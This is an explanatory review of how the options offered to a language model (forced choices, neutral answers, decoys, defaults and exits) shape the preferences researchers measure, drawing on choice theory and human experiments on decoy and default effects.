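# How the options offered change the preferences measured in language models

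## How preferences are read from a language model's choices

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants are language models with further training in answering people. When asked to choose between two options, such a model will usually pick one. In recent years, researchers have written pairs of options, collected thousands of answers and used them to work out which outcomes a model ranks above others. These rankings are the model's measured preferences.

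A model's answers depend partly on which answers the researchers allow. A question that accepts only "A" or "B" leaves no way to answer "about the same" or "neither". The full set of answers offered in a question is its *menu*. Economists and psychologists have known for decades that people's choices can shift when the menu changes, but the evidence for language models is recent.

Some people already rely on these measurements. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to questioning every model before retiring it and publishing the answers, and it has given some Claude models the ability to end a distressing conversation. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, notes that both policies depend on measuring what a model prefers. Anthropic also includes task preferences in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos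 Preview. Auditors of model values use the same methods. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, ran 102,960 comparisons between teaching scenarios to find out which educational principles OpenAI's GPT-5.1 favors. Models' preferences also matter to people who let software choose for them. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models pick hotel rooms for a user and calculated how much of the user's money each model would spend on a harbor view.

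### From answers to probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0 the software always picks the top-scoring token, at 1 it uses the computed probabilities, and higher values make the probabilities more even. So at temperature 1, the same question may produce "A" seven times in ten and "B" the other three.

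Researchers can estimate the underlying probability by asking the model many times and counting its answers, or read it directly from the model if the developer has released the model's internals. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used both methods, counting answers for the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, proved that the two methods approach the same figure as the number of runs grows, provided the sampling is undistorted. Reading the probability directly takes less computation.

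A single answer is a poor record of a model's preferences. Suppose a model is choosing between two diaper brands at temperature 0, and Pampers cuts its price. If the model's probability of choosing Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its answer changes to Pampers. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.49 instead, the answer stays the same, even though the probability has changed much more.

A probability can be expressed as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of its odds. A 75% chance has odds of 3 to 1, so its log-odds are about 1.1. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 25% chance has log-odds of about −1.1. In a language model at temperature 1, the log-odds of the token "A" over the token "B" equal the score of "A" minus the score of "B". Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the scores as a direct measure of how much the model values each option.

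Models sometimes refuse to choose between "A" and "B". Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) report in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that refusals are frequent in hard ethical cases, where a model may add that it is picking at random. Suppose a model gives 30% of its probability to "A", 10% to "B" and 60% to the opening words of a refusal. If the researcher rescales the two letters to add up to 100%, "A" gets 75%, the same as for a model that always answers and picks "A" 75% of the time. The rate of refusal also varies with the question format. When Hung put the same outcomes to the same eight models, a format asking for a rate of exchange between outcomes produced 71.9% usable answers, and one that graded costs in words produced 92.3%.

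A model's choice can also depend on the order of the options. Several of the smaller models Reusens and colleagues tested picked the first hotel room regardless of its features, and the team left them out of the main analysis. Researchers usually control for order by asking every question in both orders and averaging the results. Chawla and colleagues also used four wordings of each question and replaced the option letters with random labels.

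### From win rates to scores

With 144 scenarios, as in Autenrieth's audit, there are 10,296 pairs and as many win rates. A statistical model boils them down to one score per option. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo first worked out in the 1920s for chess players. If option $i$ has score $\lambda_i$ and option $j$ has score $\lambda_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i} + e^{\lambda_j}}$$

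If two options have scores of 1.1 and 0, the first wins about 75% of the time, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3 and $e^0$ is 1. The first score minus the second is the log-odds that the first option wins. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best reproduce all the observed win rates.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Scores of 5.1 and 4 also give a 75% win rate, so a high score doesn't show whether the model treats an outcome as good or merely as the least bad on the list. Some later designs use an opt-out, an option to take neither, as a zero point. The gaps also add up, so if a third option scores 1.1 below the second, it scores 2.2 below the first. The first should then beat the third at odds of about 9 to 1, a 90% win rate. Researchers can test this prediction by offering the model that pair, which it may not have been asked about before.

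The Thurstonian model instead treats an option's value as a new draw from a normal distribution each time, so the normal curve replaces the formula above. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models usually fit very similarly in practice.

Both models assume a single ranking plus noise, and that assumption can fail. In questions about whom a runaway car should hit, Chawla and colleagues found that the open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking could produce this cycle only by chance. Across seven language models and four tasks, such violations were nearly always too large for chance to explain. Software will still fit scores to data like these,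 so studies should report how well the scores fit the choices.

### The best-known study: *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this procedure on a large scale. They wrote 500 short outcomes, among them "You receive a kayak," a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike, and presented pairs of them to 23 models. For each pair, they asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". This is a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of the listed alternatives and cannot give a neutral answer or decline to choose. The team presented the options in both orders and, for most experiments, asked each question ten times at temperature 1. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about, favoring outcomes with similar scores and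 few comparisons so far. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, whose scores they call *utilities*.

Its main claim is that preferences grow more coherent as models grow larger and more capable. Larger models answered more consistently when a question was repeated or its options were reordered. Circular preferences fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately. Some of the preferences also worried the researchers, who calculated that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

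Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that a good fit proves little, because one can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices without learning whether the pattern extends to new ones. They took 100 outcomes from the same collection, wrote seven increasingly attractive versions of each, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A coherent chooser should never pick a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. Across 16 model configurations, the win rates rose without any reversal in only 59.5% of cases. Larger models did not reliably do better. For example, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1%, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%. Letting both models reason before answering raised their scores, but Mini still scored higher.

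This test is strict because one small dip among seven points counts as failure, and most of the curves did slope upward. Small models also often learn from larger ones, which makes comparisons by size harder to interpret. The newer results don't overturn the basic finding that models' choices have a good deal of structure, but they weaken the case that coherence simply comes with scale.

In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the two options presented in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was 10,000 dollars and the car in both orders when it was 1,000. At 3,000 dollars, it answered "A", the first option, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models express indifference by always picking "A" when the format gives them no other way. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 result, and across many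 models this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices held back from the fit.

The improvement in fit is good evidence that such pairs should be entered as 50–50, but weaker evidence about what that number means. The same behavior could come from a model that values the car and the money equally, one that has no ranking between them over some range of prices, or one that defaults to the first letter whenever its scores are close. A forced choice records all three identically. The same doubt applies to the finding that larger models are more decisive. The team read this as a sign of more complete preferences, but the format gave models no way to report an incomplete one.

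Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results held when the presentation changed. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they varied the language, the punctuation, the phrasing of the question and the option labels, and they placed the question inside long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these variations. But in every check, the model still had to choose one of two options.

### What the word "preference" covers

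In this literature a preference is a pattern in choices. Chawla and colleagues say they mean only that a model behaves *as if* it had an ordering of the options, with no claim about the mechanism. The word also does not imply that the model experiences anything. In the philosophical review *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) discusses a study in which Ren and colleagues extended the forced-choice method to 56 models. They showed each model pairs of conversations, formatted as though it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. Williams argues that such answers do not show whether the model has something that works like pleasure or is expressing a preference, making a value judgment or playing a role. Even a state that did work like pleasure might involve no feeling.

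Researchers also distinguish *stated* from *revealed* preferences. A stated preference is what a model says it values when asked in the abstract, for instance whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. A revealed preference is what its choices in concrete cases imply it values, for instance when it must decide whether to disclose a particular secret. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way, but usage varies elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues class their forced choices as mainly stated preferences, while Buchanan and Foster describe a one-letter answer about investments as revealed. Neither kind of question alone shows what a model would do with real money or tools.

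*Stability* is agreement between readings of the same preference when the menu, the wording or the *instrument* changes. An instrument is a question format together with its rule for turning answers into scores. *Validity* is whether a reading measures the preference it is meant to measure. Readings can be stable without being valid. For example, if a model always picks the first hotel room listed and the room with the harbor view is always listed first, the model will choose that room however the question is worded, but its choice will reflect the room's position in the list rather than a preference for the view. Hung argues that an instrument cannot establish its own validity, since the check needs at least one other instrument, and published instruments do give conflicting results.

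### Four ways to change the menu

The evidence on menus concerns four kinds of change, and the choice between a car and 3,000 dollars can illustrate each of them.

A *neutral answer* ranks neither alternative above the other. Adding "C: equal preference" or "D: depends" turns the forced choice into what Mahajan and colleagues call an expanded choice. GPT-4o could then report indifference instead of repeating a letter. "Equal preference" ranks the car and the money equally, while "depends" may mean that the model has no ranking until it knows more.

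The researcher can also add a *further alternative*, such as 2,500 dollars, to a choice between a car and 3,000 dollars. The new option is a *decoy* because it is plainly worse than 3,000 dollars but not plainly worse than the car. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding it should not change the odds between the original two options. Nothing in a language model's design guarantees this, because the model computes its scores from the whole prompt, including the decoy. Businesses still rely on the condition. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) concerns Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a customer's list. Customers compare those probabilities across calls and set cut-offs on them, which makes sense only if an option's probability does not depend on the other options listed.

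A *default* is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. For example, the car is yours unless you ask for the money, or a booking page opens with the refundable rate already ticked. Setting a default adds no outcome, and both options remain available.

An *exit* lets the model end the whole conversation or task, whereas an opt-out lets it decline both the car and the money and move on to the next question. Once a model exits, the researcher has data only from the questions it stayed for.

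## Choice theory: when a longer menu should change a choice

An added option usually takes some choices away from the options already on the menu. Theories of choice differ over which options should lose them, and over whether any option could gain. The simplest comes from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that each option has a fixed strength $v$. The chance of choosing an option from a menu $S$ is its share of all the strength on that menu:

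$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

This is the usual form of Luce's choice axiom. On a menu of two, it is the Bradley–Terry model, with each strength equal to $e^{\lambda}$. On longer menus, it implies IIA. Divide the probability of option $i$ by the probability of option $j$, and the sums at the bottom cancel:

$$\frac{P(i \text{ from } S)}{P(j \text{ from } S)} = \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

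Nothing about the other options remains, so the odds between $i$ and $j$ are the same on every menu that contains both.

Suppose A has strength 6 and B has strength 3. When only these two are offered, the chooser picks A two thirds of the time. Adding an opt-out of strength 3 brings the total strength to 12, so A gets 50%, and B and the opt-out get 25% each. A and B each lose a quarter of their former share, and the odds of A to B are still 2 to 1.

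If this holds, researchers can measure A against B once and reuse the result on any menu. But *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that neither of the two well-known tests for it suits most experiments. Luce's 1959 test needs choices from every possible menu, and ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more. The other test covers only pairs, so choices can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly even if the odds between two options change when a third is added.

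### The copy test

Suppose the new option is a copy of B instead of an opt-out. The copy also has strength 3, so Luce's rule again gives 50% for A and 25% each for B and its copy. But adding a second B gives someone who picks A over B two times in three little reason to pick A less often.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960 with an example about records, which *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) works through in detail. A buyer is choosing between a Beethoven symphony and a Debussy suite when the shop adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. The buyer's real decision is still between Beethoven and Debussy.

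In *Elimination by aspects* (1972), the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory that handles such cases. Each option is a set of aspects, such as "Beethoven" or "costs under ten dollars". The chooser picks one aspect at random, with weightier aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left.

In the running example, let A's aspect weigh 6 and let B and its copy share an aspect that weighs 3. Each copy also has some trivial mark of its own, such as the record label, with weight $w$. The chooser starts with A's aspect, and so ends up with A, with probability

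$$\frac{6}{6 + 3 + 2w}$$

A's probability approaches two thirds as $w$ shrinks toward zero, and the two copies of B split the remaining third. Adding a copy of B to the menu therefore lowers A's probability from two thirds to one half under Luce's rule, but leaves it at two thirds under Tversky's. The two theories agree when no option shares an aspect with any other.

Adding copies can even change which option is chosen most often. Suppose the buyer favors Beethoven over Debussy by 52% to 48%. If the shop stocks two Beethoven recordings, the buyer picks each one 26% of the time and still picks Debussy 48% of the time, so the Debussy is now the most popular record. Kohli and Jedidi derive this reversal from Tversky's theory. The buyer's preference between the composers hasn't changed, but a researcher who looked only at the top answer would report that it had flipped.

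Another way to deal with copies is to keep Luce's formula and let the strengths depend on the menu. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model of this kind, the universal logit. An option's score, the logarithm of its strength, is a base value plus an adjustment for each other option present, for each pair of other options, and so on. When a copy of B is added, B's score drops by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so its strength halves to 1.5 and A keeps 6 parts in 9. A decoy would add a positive adjustment to the score of the option that beats it.

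The universal logit can reproduce any set of choice probabilities, because one can set each option's score on each menu to the logarithm of its observed probability. A good fit is therefore no evidence for it. The model is useful for describing menu effects, but it makes no predictions until someone restricts how the scores can vary with the menu.

### Why a rising share is stronger evidence

*Regularity* is a weaker condition than IIA, and it still holds in the copy test. It requires that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already on the menu (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026, *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*). Luce's rule satisfies regularity because a new option only increases the denominator in its formula. Tversky's theory also satisfies it.

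Breaking regularity is more serious because it rules out even a chooser whose ranking of the options changes from moment to moment but who always takes the highest-ranked option available. Tversky thought of choice this way. In his view, a choice is fully determined at any given moment, and the probabilities arise because people's states of mind change. A's share is then the proportion of moments at which A ranks above everything else on the menu. A new option can lower that share by outranking A at some of those moments, but it can't raise it, because adding an option never moves A into first place.

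Such a chooser can easily break IIA. Adding a copy of B takes choices from B and none from A, which changes the odds between A and B even though the rankings stay the same. A failure of IIA may therefore show only that some options are closer substitutes than others. But if A's share rises from 67% to 75% when option C is added to the menu, no fixed mix of rankings can explain the rise. The presence of C must have changed how A compared with the original alternatives in at least 8 choices out of 100. Experiments with decoys have found such rises in people.

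Some evidence against Luce's rule can come from menus of two alone. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) review a set of consistency principles and how serious and robust the violations of each are. They note that IIA implies weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. So a circular pattern in pairwise choices that is too strong to be chance rules out a fixed strength for each option.

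### When the choosers who leave are not typical

Suppose a researcher asks a question 100 times, and 67 runs choose A and 33 choose B. The researcher then adds an exit. It draws 45 of the runs that would have chosen A and 5 of those that would have chosen B, which leaves 22 for A and 28 for B. B now leads, although no run switched between A and B. This is *selective abstention*. Under Luce's rule, an exit just as popular would have drawn from A and B in proportion and left A ahead:

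| | A | B | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit on the menu | 67 | 33 | none |
| Exit that draws in proportion (Luce) | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Exit that draws mostly from A | 22 | 28 | 50 |

The selective exit violates IIA but not regularity, because A and B are both chosen less often than before. But if the researcher drops the exits and reports percentages of the 50 remaining runs, B's share seems to rise from 33% to 56%, which looks like a violation of regularity.

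Keeping all 100 runs in the denominator avoids this mistake and gives a minimum for the number of runs that switched from A to B. B can gain only from runs that would otherwise have chosen A, so if B's count had risen by 10, at least 10 runs must have switched. Here B's count fell, so the totals could have occurred without any switching. They could also have occurred if 10 runs had moved from A to B while 35 other A runs and 15 B runs left.

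A shopper choosing between two options may leave with nothing because that seems better than either one. Basu Mallik and colleagues model a different reason, which is that comparing the options takes too much attention. In one of their rules, a chooser takes an option when they notice every attribute on which it ranks first and overlook all the other attributes. The remaining probability goes to the default, such as leaving with nothing.

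In the paper's example, the chooser notices an attribute that favors x with probability 0.6 and one that favors y with probability 0.9. If only x and y are on offer, the formula gives x 6%, y 36% and the default 58%. Adding z, which ranks last on both attributes, raises the default to 78%. More people choose the default, although it has become no more attractive and hardly anyone wants z. The size of the effect depends heavily on the rule. Under a second rule in the same paper, which also gives options credit for ranking second or third, the default gets only 25% with the same three options.

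### Sen's reasonable exceptions

A chooser who breaks both IIA and regularity may still be sensible. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. Adding the second apple raises the first apple's share from zero, yet the guest is only following a rule of good manners.

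In another of Sen's cases, a guest would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home if the invitation is for a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest doesn't want the cocaine, but learns something from the offer about the host, and so about what having tea there would be like. Sen called this the epistemic value of the menu. Luce and Howard Raiffa had made a similar point in 1957 about restaurants, where a diner may order differently after seeing frog's legs on the menu and concluding that the kitchen is good.

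In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen turned to cases in which the act of choosing matters in itself. A guest at a garden party would be glad to sit in the most comfortable chair if the host led the way to it, but wouldn't rush over to claim it. The guest would end up in the same chair either way, but rushing to claim it would be greedy. The apple example is more like this one than like the tea example, because the guest learns nothing from the second apple but can now take one and leave one for somebody else.

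A common reply is that such examples describe the options in too little detail. "The last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, so choosing differently between them does not violate IIA, which compares the same options across menus. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, apply this reply to the tea example. Their guest ranks tea in a cocaine-free home first, then staying home, then tea in a home with cocaine, and cocaine last. Both kinds of tea are possible under the shorter invitation, but the longer one rules out tea in a cocaine-free home. A single ranking of outcomes, together with some attitude to uncertainty, therefore explains both decisions.

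For the apple, they leave the options unchanged and add a norm, defined as a list of forbidden pairs, each a menu and an option on it. The guest picks the best option that the norm permits. If the norm forbids taking the apple when the menu is "one apple or nothing", the guest takes nothing but can still prefer apples to nothing.

Both repairs risk explaining too much. If every change of menu may create new options or introduce a new norm, almost no pattern of choices counts as inconsistent, and IIA can no longer be tested. Bossert and Suzumura don't limit where a norm may come from. Their conditions can be tested only once somebody has specified the norm. Evidence for the norm has to come from outside the choices being tested, which is much of what Sen was arguing. For example, one could check whether the guest also leaves the last biscuit.

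### A tie or no ranking

Someone who cannot choose between a car and 3,000 dollars may value them equally, which is indifference, or may have no ranking of the two, which is an incomplete preference. The *small-improvement test* is meant to separate these by raising the sum to 3,050 dollars. If the person prefers 3,050 dollars to 3,000 and values the car and 3,000 dollars equally, they must prefer 3,050 dollars to the car. If they still have no preference between 3,050 dollars and the car, they were not indifferent between the original options.

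The improvement has to be large enough to notice but too small to decide the choice by itself. For example, 50,000 dollars would be too much, because it would clearly be better than the car.

When choices are noisy, the test predicts percentages. Suppose 3,050 dollars beats 3,000 dollars 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1, and 3,000 dollars beats the car 50% of the time. Under Luce's rule the odds multiply, so 3,050 dollars should also beat the car 95% of the time. If the actual figure is 51%, the options do not lie on a single scale of strength.

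That would still not prove that the preference is incomplete, because elimination by aspects predicts much the same result. The extra 50 dollars decides the choice between the two sums because it is their only difference, but it is one minor aspect among many when the larger sum is compared with the car. Yet Tversky's chooser always has a full ranking, though it changes from moment to moment. To distinguish an unstable ranking from an incomplete one, the researcher needs further evidence, such as what people do when they already hold one of the options.

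### A model of status quo bias

People often stay with what they have, a tendency known as *status quo bias*. In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), Masatlioglu and Ok set out to build a theory of rational choice that allows for this bias and includes the standard theory as a special case. Their more general *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013) describes each choice by a pair $(S, x)$, where $S$ is the menu and $x$ is the default. Without a default, the chooser takes the option with the highest utility on the menu. When $x$ is the default, the chooser maximizes the same utility, but only among the options that are appealing relative to $x$. In one form of the model, an option is appealing only if it is at least as good as $x$ on every criterion the chooser cares about.

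Consider three jobs, scored on two criteria, with the total as the utility:

| | Pay | Free time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job J | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Job K | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Job L | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Someone with no job takes K. Someone who already has J rules out K, which offers less free time than J, and moves to L. The default, J, has changed the choice from K to L even though the person doesn't keep it. Someone who starts in K stays, because neither of the other jobs pays as well, and someone who starts in L also stays.

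The model can be tested. It implies that being the default never harms an option in a choice between two, so it would fail if people chose x over y when neither was the default but chose y once x became the default. It also implies that a bad enough default has no influence. Masatlioglu and Ok give the example of a person with job offers in Boston and San Diego whose default is homelessness. They say this assumption looks doubtful if the default is instead a job in New York that the person is sure to leave, because that job may still affect how Boston compares with San Diego.

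People who stay in K or L behave as if they had no ranking of the two jobs. If L's pay rises from 6 to 6.1, a person in K still won't move. But in this model that person does have a complete ranking, which shows in their choices whenever there is no default. Staying in whichever job is the default is therefore good evidence that the criteria conflict, but weaker evidence that the person has no ranking.

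### Telling the explanations apart

Adding the exit described earlier changed the totals from 67 choices of A and 33 of B to 22 and 28. If the researcher sees only those totals, choice theory allows at least four explanations, and more than one may be true.

The choosers may have inferred something from the menu, perhaps that A is unpleasant because an exit was offered. If so, hinting in words that A is unpleasant, without offering an exit, should also move choices from A to B. Telling them that a coin toss decided whether to include the exit should weaken the effect, because the exit's presence would then not be evidence about A.

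The easiest way to see selection is to ask for A or B first and offer the exit afterward. If the first answers still split 67 to 33 and most of the runs that take the exit had picked A, the exits explain the reversal. Answering the first question might change which runs take the exit, so some runs should go straight to the three-option menu for comparison.

Incomplete preferences could explain the selection. The 45 runs that left A may never have ranked it above B, and may have picked it only because they had to answer. If so, slightly improving either option should do little to settle their choice between the two, and they should tend to keep whichever one the researcher sets as the default. Runs with a firm preference for A would keep choosing A when B was the default. If they still left A once an exit was available, they more likely did so because they valued leaving more than A.

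Finally, the shift may be an artefact of the format. An exit makes the list longer and may move A or B to a different position. Researchers can test this by shuffling the options and by replacing the exit with a third entry that nobody can choose. If A still loses its lead, the chance to leave was not the cause. A dummy entry that is blank or marked "unavailable" without explanation may puzzle choosers and give them something new to interpret. One marked "sold out" is less likely to do so, although it might suggest that other people wanted it.

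## What experiments and surveys with people found

Researchers mostly test language models with copies of experiments that psychologists, economists and survey researchers first ran on people. Some of the original results are large and easy to reproduce, but others depend on details that can easily be lost in copying, such as whether a product's quality appears as a number or in a photograph.

### Decoys and middle options

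Regularity held up well in early experiments, and Luce wrote in 1977 that nobody had found an exception. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, then found a simple way to violate it. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, each described by two numbers. In one example, one six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. The decoy is a third six-pack at $1.80 with a rating of 40, so only the first beer clearly beats it. Researchers call the option that beats the decoy the *target* and the other the *competitor*.

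Students picked the decoy only 2% of the time, yet its presence raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Decoys that matched the target on its better feature and fell short on its worse one, like the $1.80 beer rated 40, added 13 points. Another type, such as a $2.20 beer that matched the target's quality, added only 4. Making a decoy even worse, for instance by cutting its rating from 40 to 30, had no additional effect.

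Two weeks later, 93 of the students answered again without the decoys. This time the effect was small, with the target's share at 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had simply repeated their earlier answers. Even so, of the 541 pairs of answers in which a student chose the target or the competitor both times, 109, or a fifth, changed. In 69 of those, the student had picked the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent, as the theory predicts. The other 40 went the opposite way, so most of the changes canceled out.

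A decoy may work by giving people a reason for their choice. Someone torn between two beers can point out that one clearly beats a third. To test this, Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, told some of his 372 students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. He promised the rest confidentiality. Overall, a $1.90 beer got 31% of choices with no decoy, 43% when it beat the decoy and 19% when its rival did. The decoy had a larger effect on students who were told they might have to justify their choices. Across the beers and cars he tested, the gap between a brand's share when it beat the decoy and its share when its rival did was 17 points wider in that group.

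Simonson also tested a *compromise effect*, in which people choose an option more often when it is the middle one. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair got 48% of choices when the menu also included a simpler, more reliable calculator and a fancier, less reliable one, compared with 26% when it was the simplest on the menu. Across five product categories, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle.

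The effect appeared even with unavailable options. Students chose between a 12-hour battery with a 2% risk of corrosion and a 14-hour battery with a 4% risk. When the list also included an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours and had a 6% risk, 40% did. A dummy entry that stands in for an exit should therefore have no features that invite comparison.

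### Decoys without numbers

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies and concluded that decoys rarely work unless the options are presented as grids of numbers. In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the riskier gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

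With televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality appeared as a rating, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when people saw sample pictures. The drop fell just short of statistical significance and did not recur in a much larger online version.

Frederick and colleagues found significant decoy effects in four of five tests that used only numbers and two of five that added pictures or descriptions to the numbers. They found none in the 27 tests where people could judge at least one feature without a number, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph. In one of these tests, adding a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water significantly reduced the share of the target, an ordinary spring water, from 70% to 52%. They also reran an earlier experiment that described quality in both numbers and words. The effect appeared with the original materials but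 disappeared when they kept only the words.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that a decoy can work only if people notice that it is worse and don't already firmly prefer one of the other two options. Firm tastes could well explain the null results with fruit and jelly beans, and some of those studies were small. The reply explains the gamble results less well, because the odds and prizes were the same in both formats and almost nobody chose the decoy in either, so people had apparently noticed that it was worse. The decoy effect is real, but it seems to depend heavily on whether people can compare the options number by number.

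### Defaults

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein made organ donation the standard example of a default effect in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. If the state's default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate. If the default was to be a donor, 82% did. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% of them agreed. Only a comparison with this group shows that the opt-in default lowered consent, while the opt-out default hardly raised it. Participants could switch from the default with a mouse click, so effort can't explain much of the gap.

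Johnson and Goldstein also compared rates of consent to organ donation in 11 European countries. Consent averaged 98% in the seven countries with an opt-out rule and about 15% in the four with an opt-in rule, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). But the 98% includes everyone who did nothing, whether they approved of donation, had never thought about it or didn't know the rule existed.

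Dallacker and colleagues looked at actual donations in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, before and after each switched to an opt-out rule. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch produced no detectable further increase. Comparing each country with its own past avoids confusing the effect of the rule with other differences between countries, but the study covered only five countries. Even under an opt-out rule, relatives can often refuse, and hospitals still need staff and equipment to carry out transplants. In their review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum were more favorable to opt-out rules, but they also called presumed consent one factor among many. Whatever the true effect on donations, it is far smaller than the gap of more than 80 points in recorded consent.

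*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, including Johnson, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely: 46 effects were significantly positive, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model of status quo bias, making one of two options the default never makes people less likely to choose it, so the negative results are evidence that the model does not describe everyone.

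A default is one kind of *nudge*, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves every option available. Researchers disagree about the evidence on nudges as a whole. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that many disappointing results had not been published. After correcting for this, they estimated an average of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also rejected the original interpretation of the data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

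The corrections also have problems. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive and that both corrections assume the true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that about half of all nudges backfire and that most of the failures are missing from the record. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot. When Replication Index analyzed only the positive results, without assuming a bell curve, the corrected average was 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60. This average describes only the positive results, and leaving out the negative ones raises it.

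Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging the effects of such different nudges. The largest effect on food choices in the collection came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, after which customers ate more of it. Simmons and colleagues consider it obvious that defaults change behavior, whatever the average effect of nudges is.

Maier and colleagues analyzed a narrower category, changes to the structure of a choice, which includes defaults. After they corrected for missing studies, the average effect in this category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies themselves and found, if anything, that studies with large effects were missing. But they warned that their checks are less reliable when results vary this much. The dispute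 gives little reason to doubt that defaults often work, but it makes 27 points a poor forecast for any particular default.

### Defaults as recommendations

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they already think of it as theirs, or because they read it as advice. *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) tested the last explanation in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Some participants played the part of policymakers, and those who favored donation were more likely to make it the default. Others saw only the default and inferred from it what the policymakers wanted people to do. The default therefore gave people real information, as Sen argued menus can, and following it could be sensible for someone who trusted whoever had set it.

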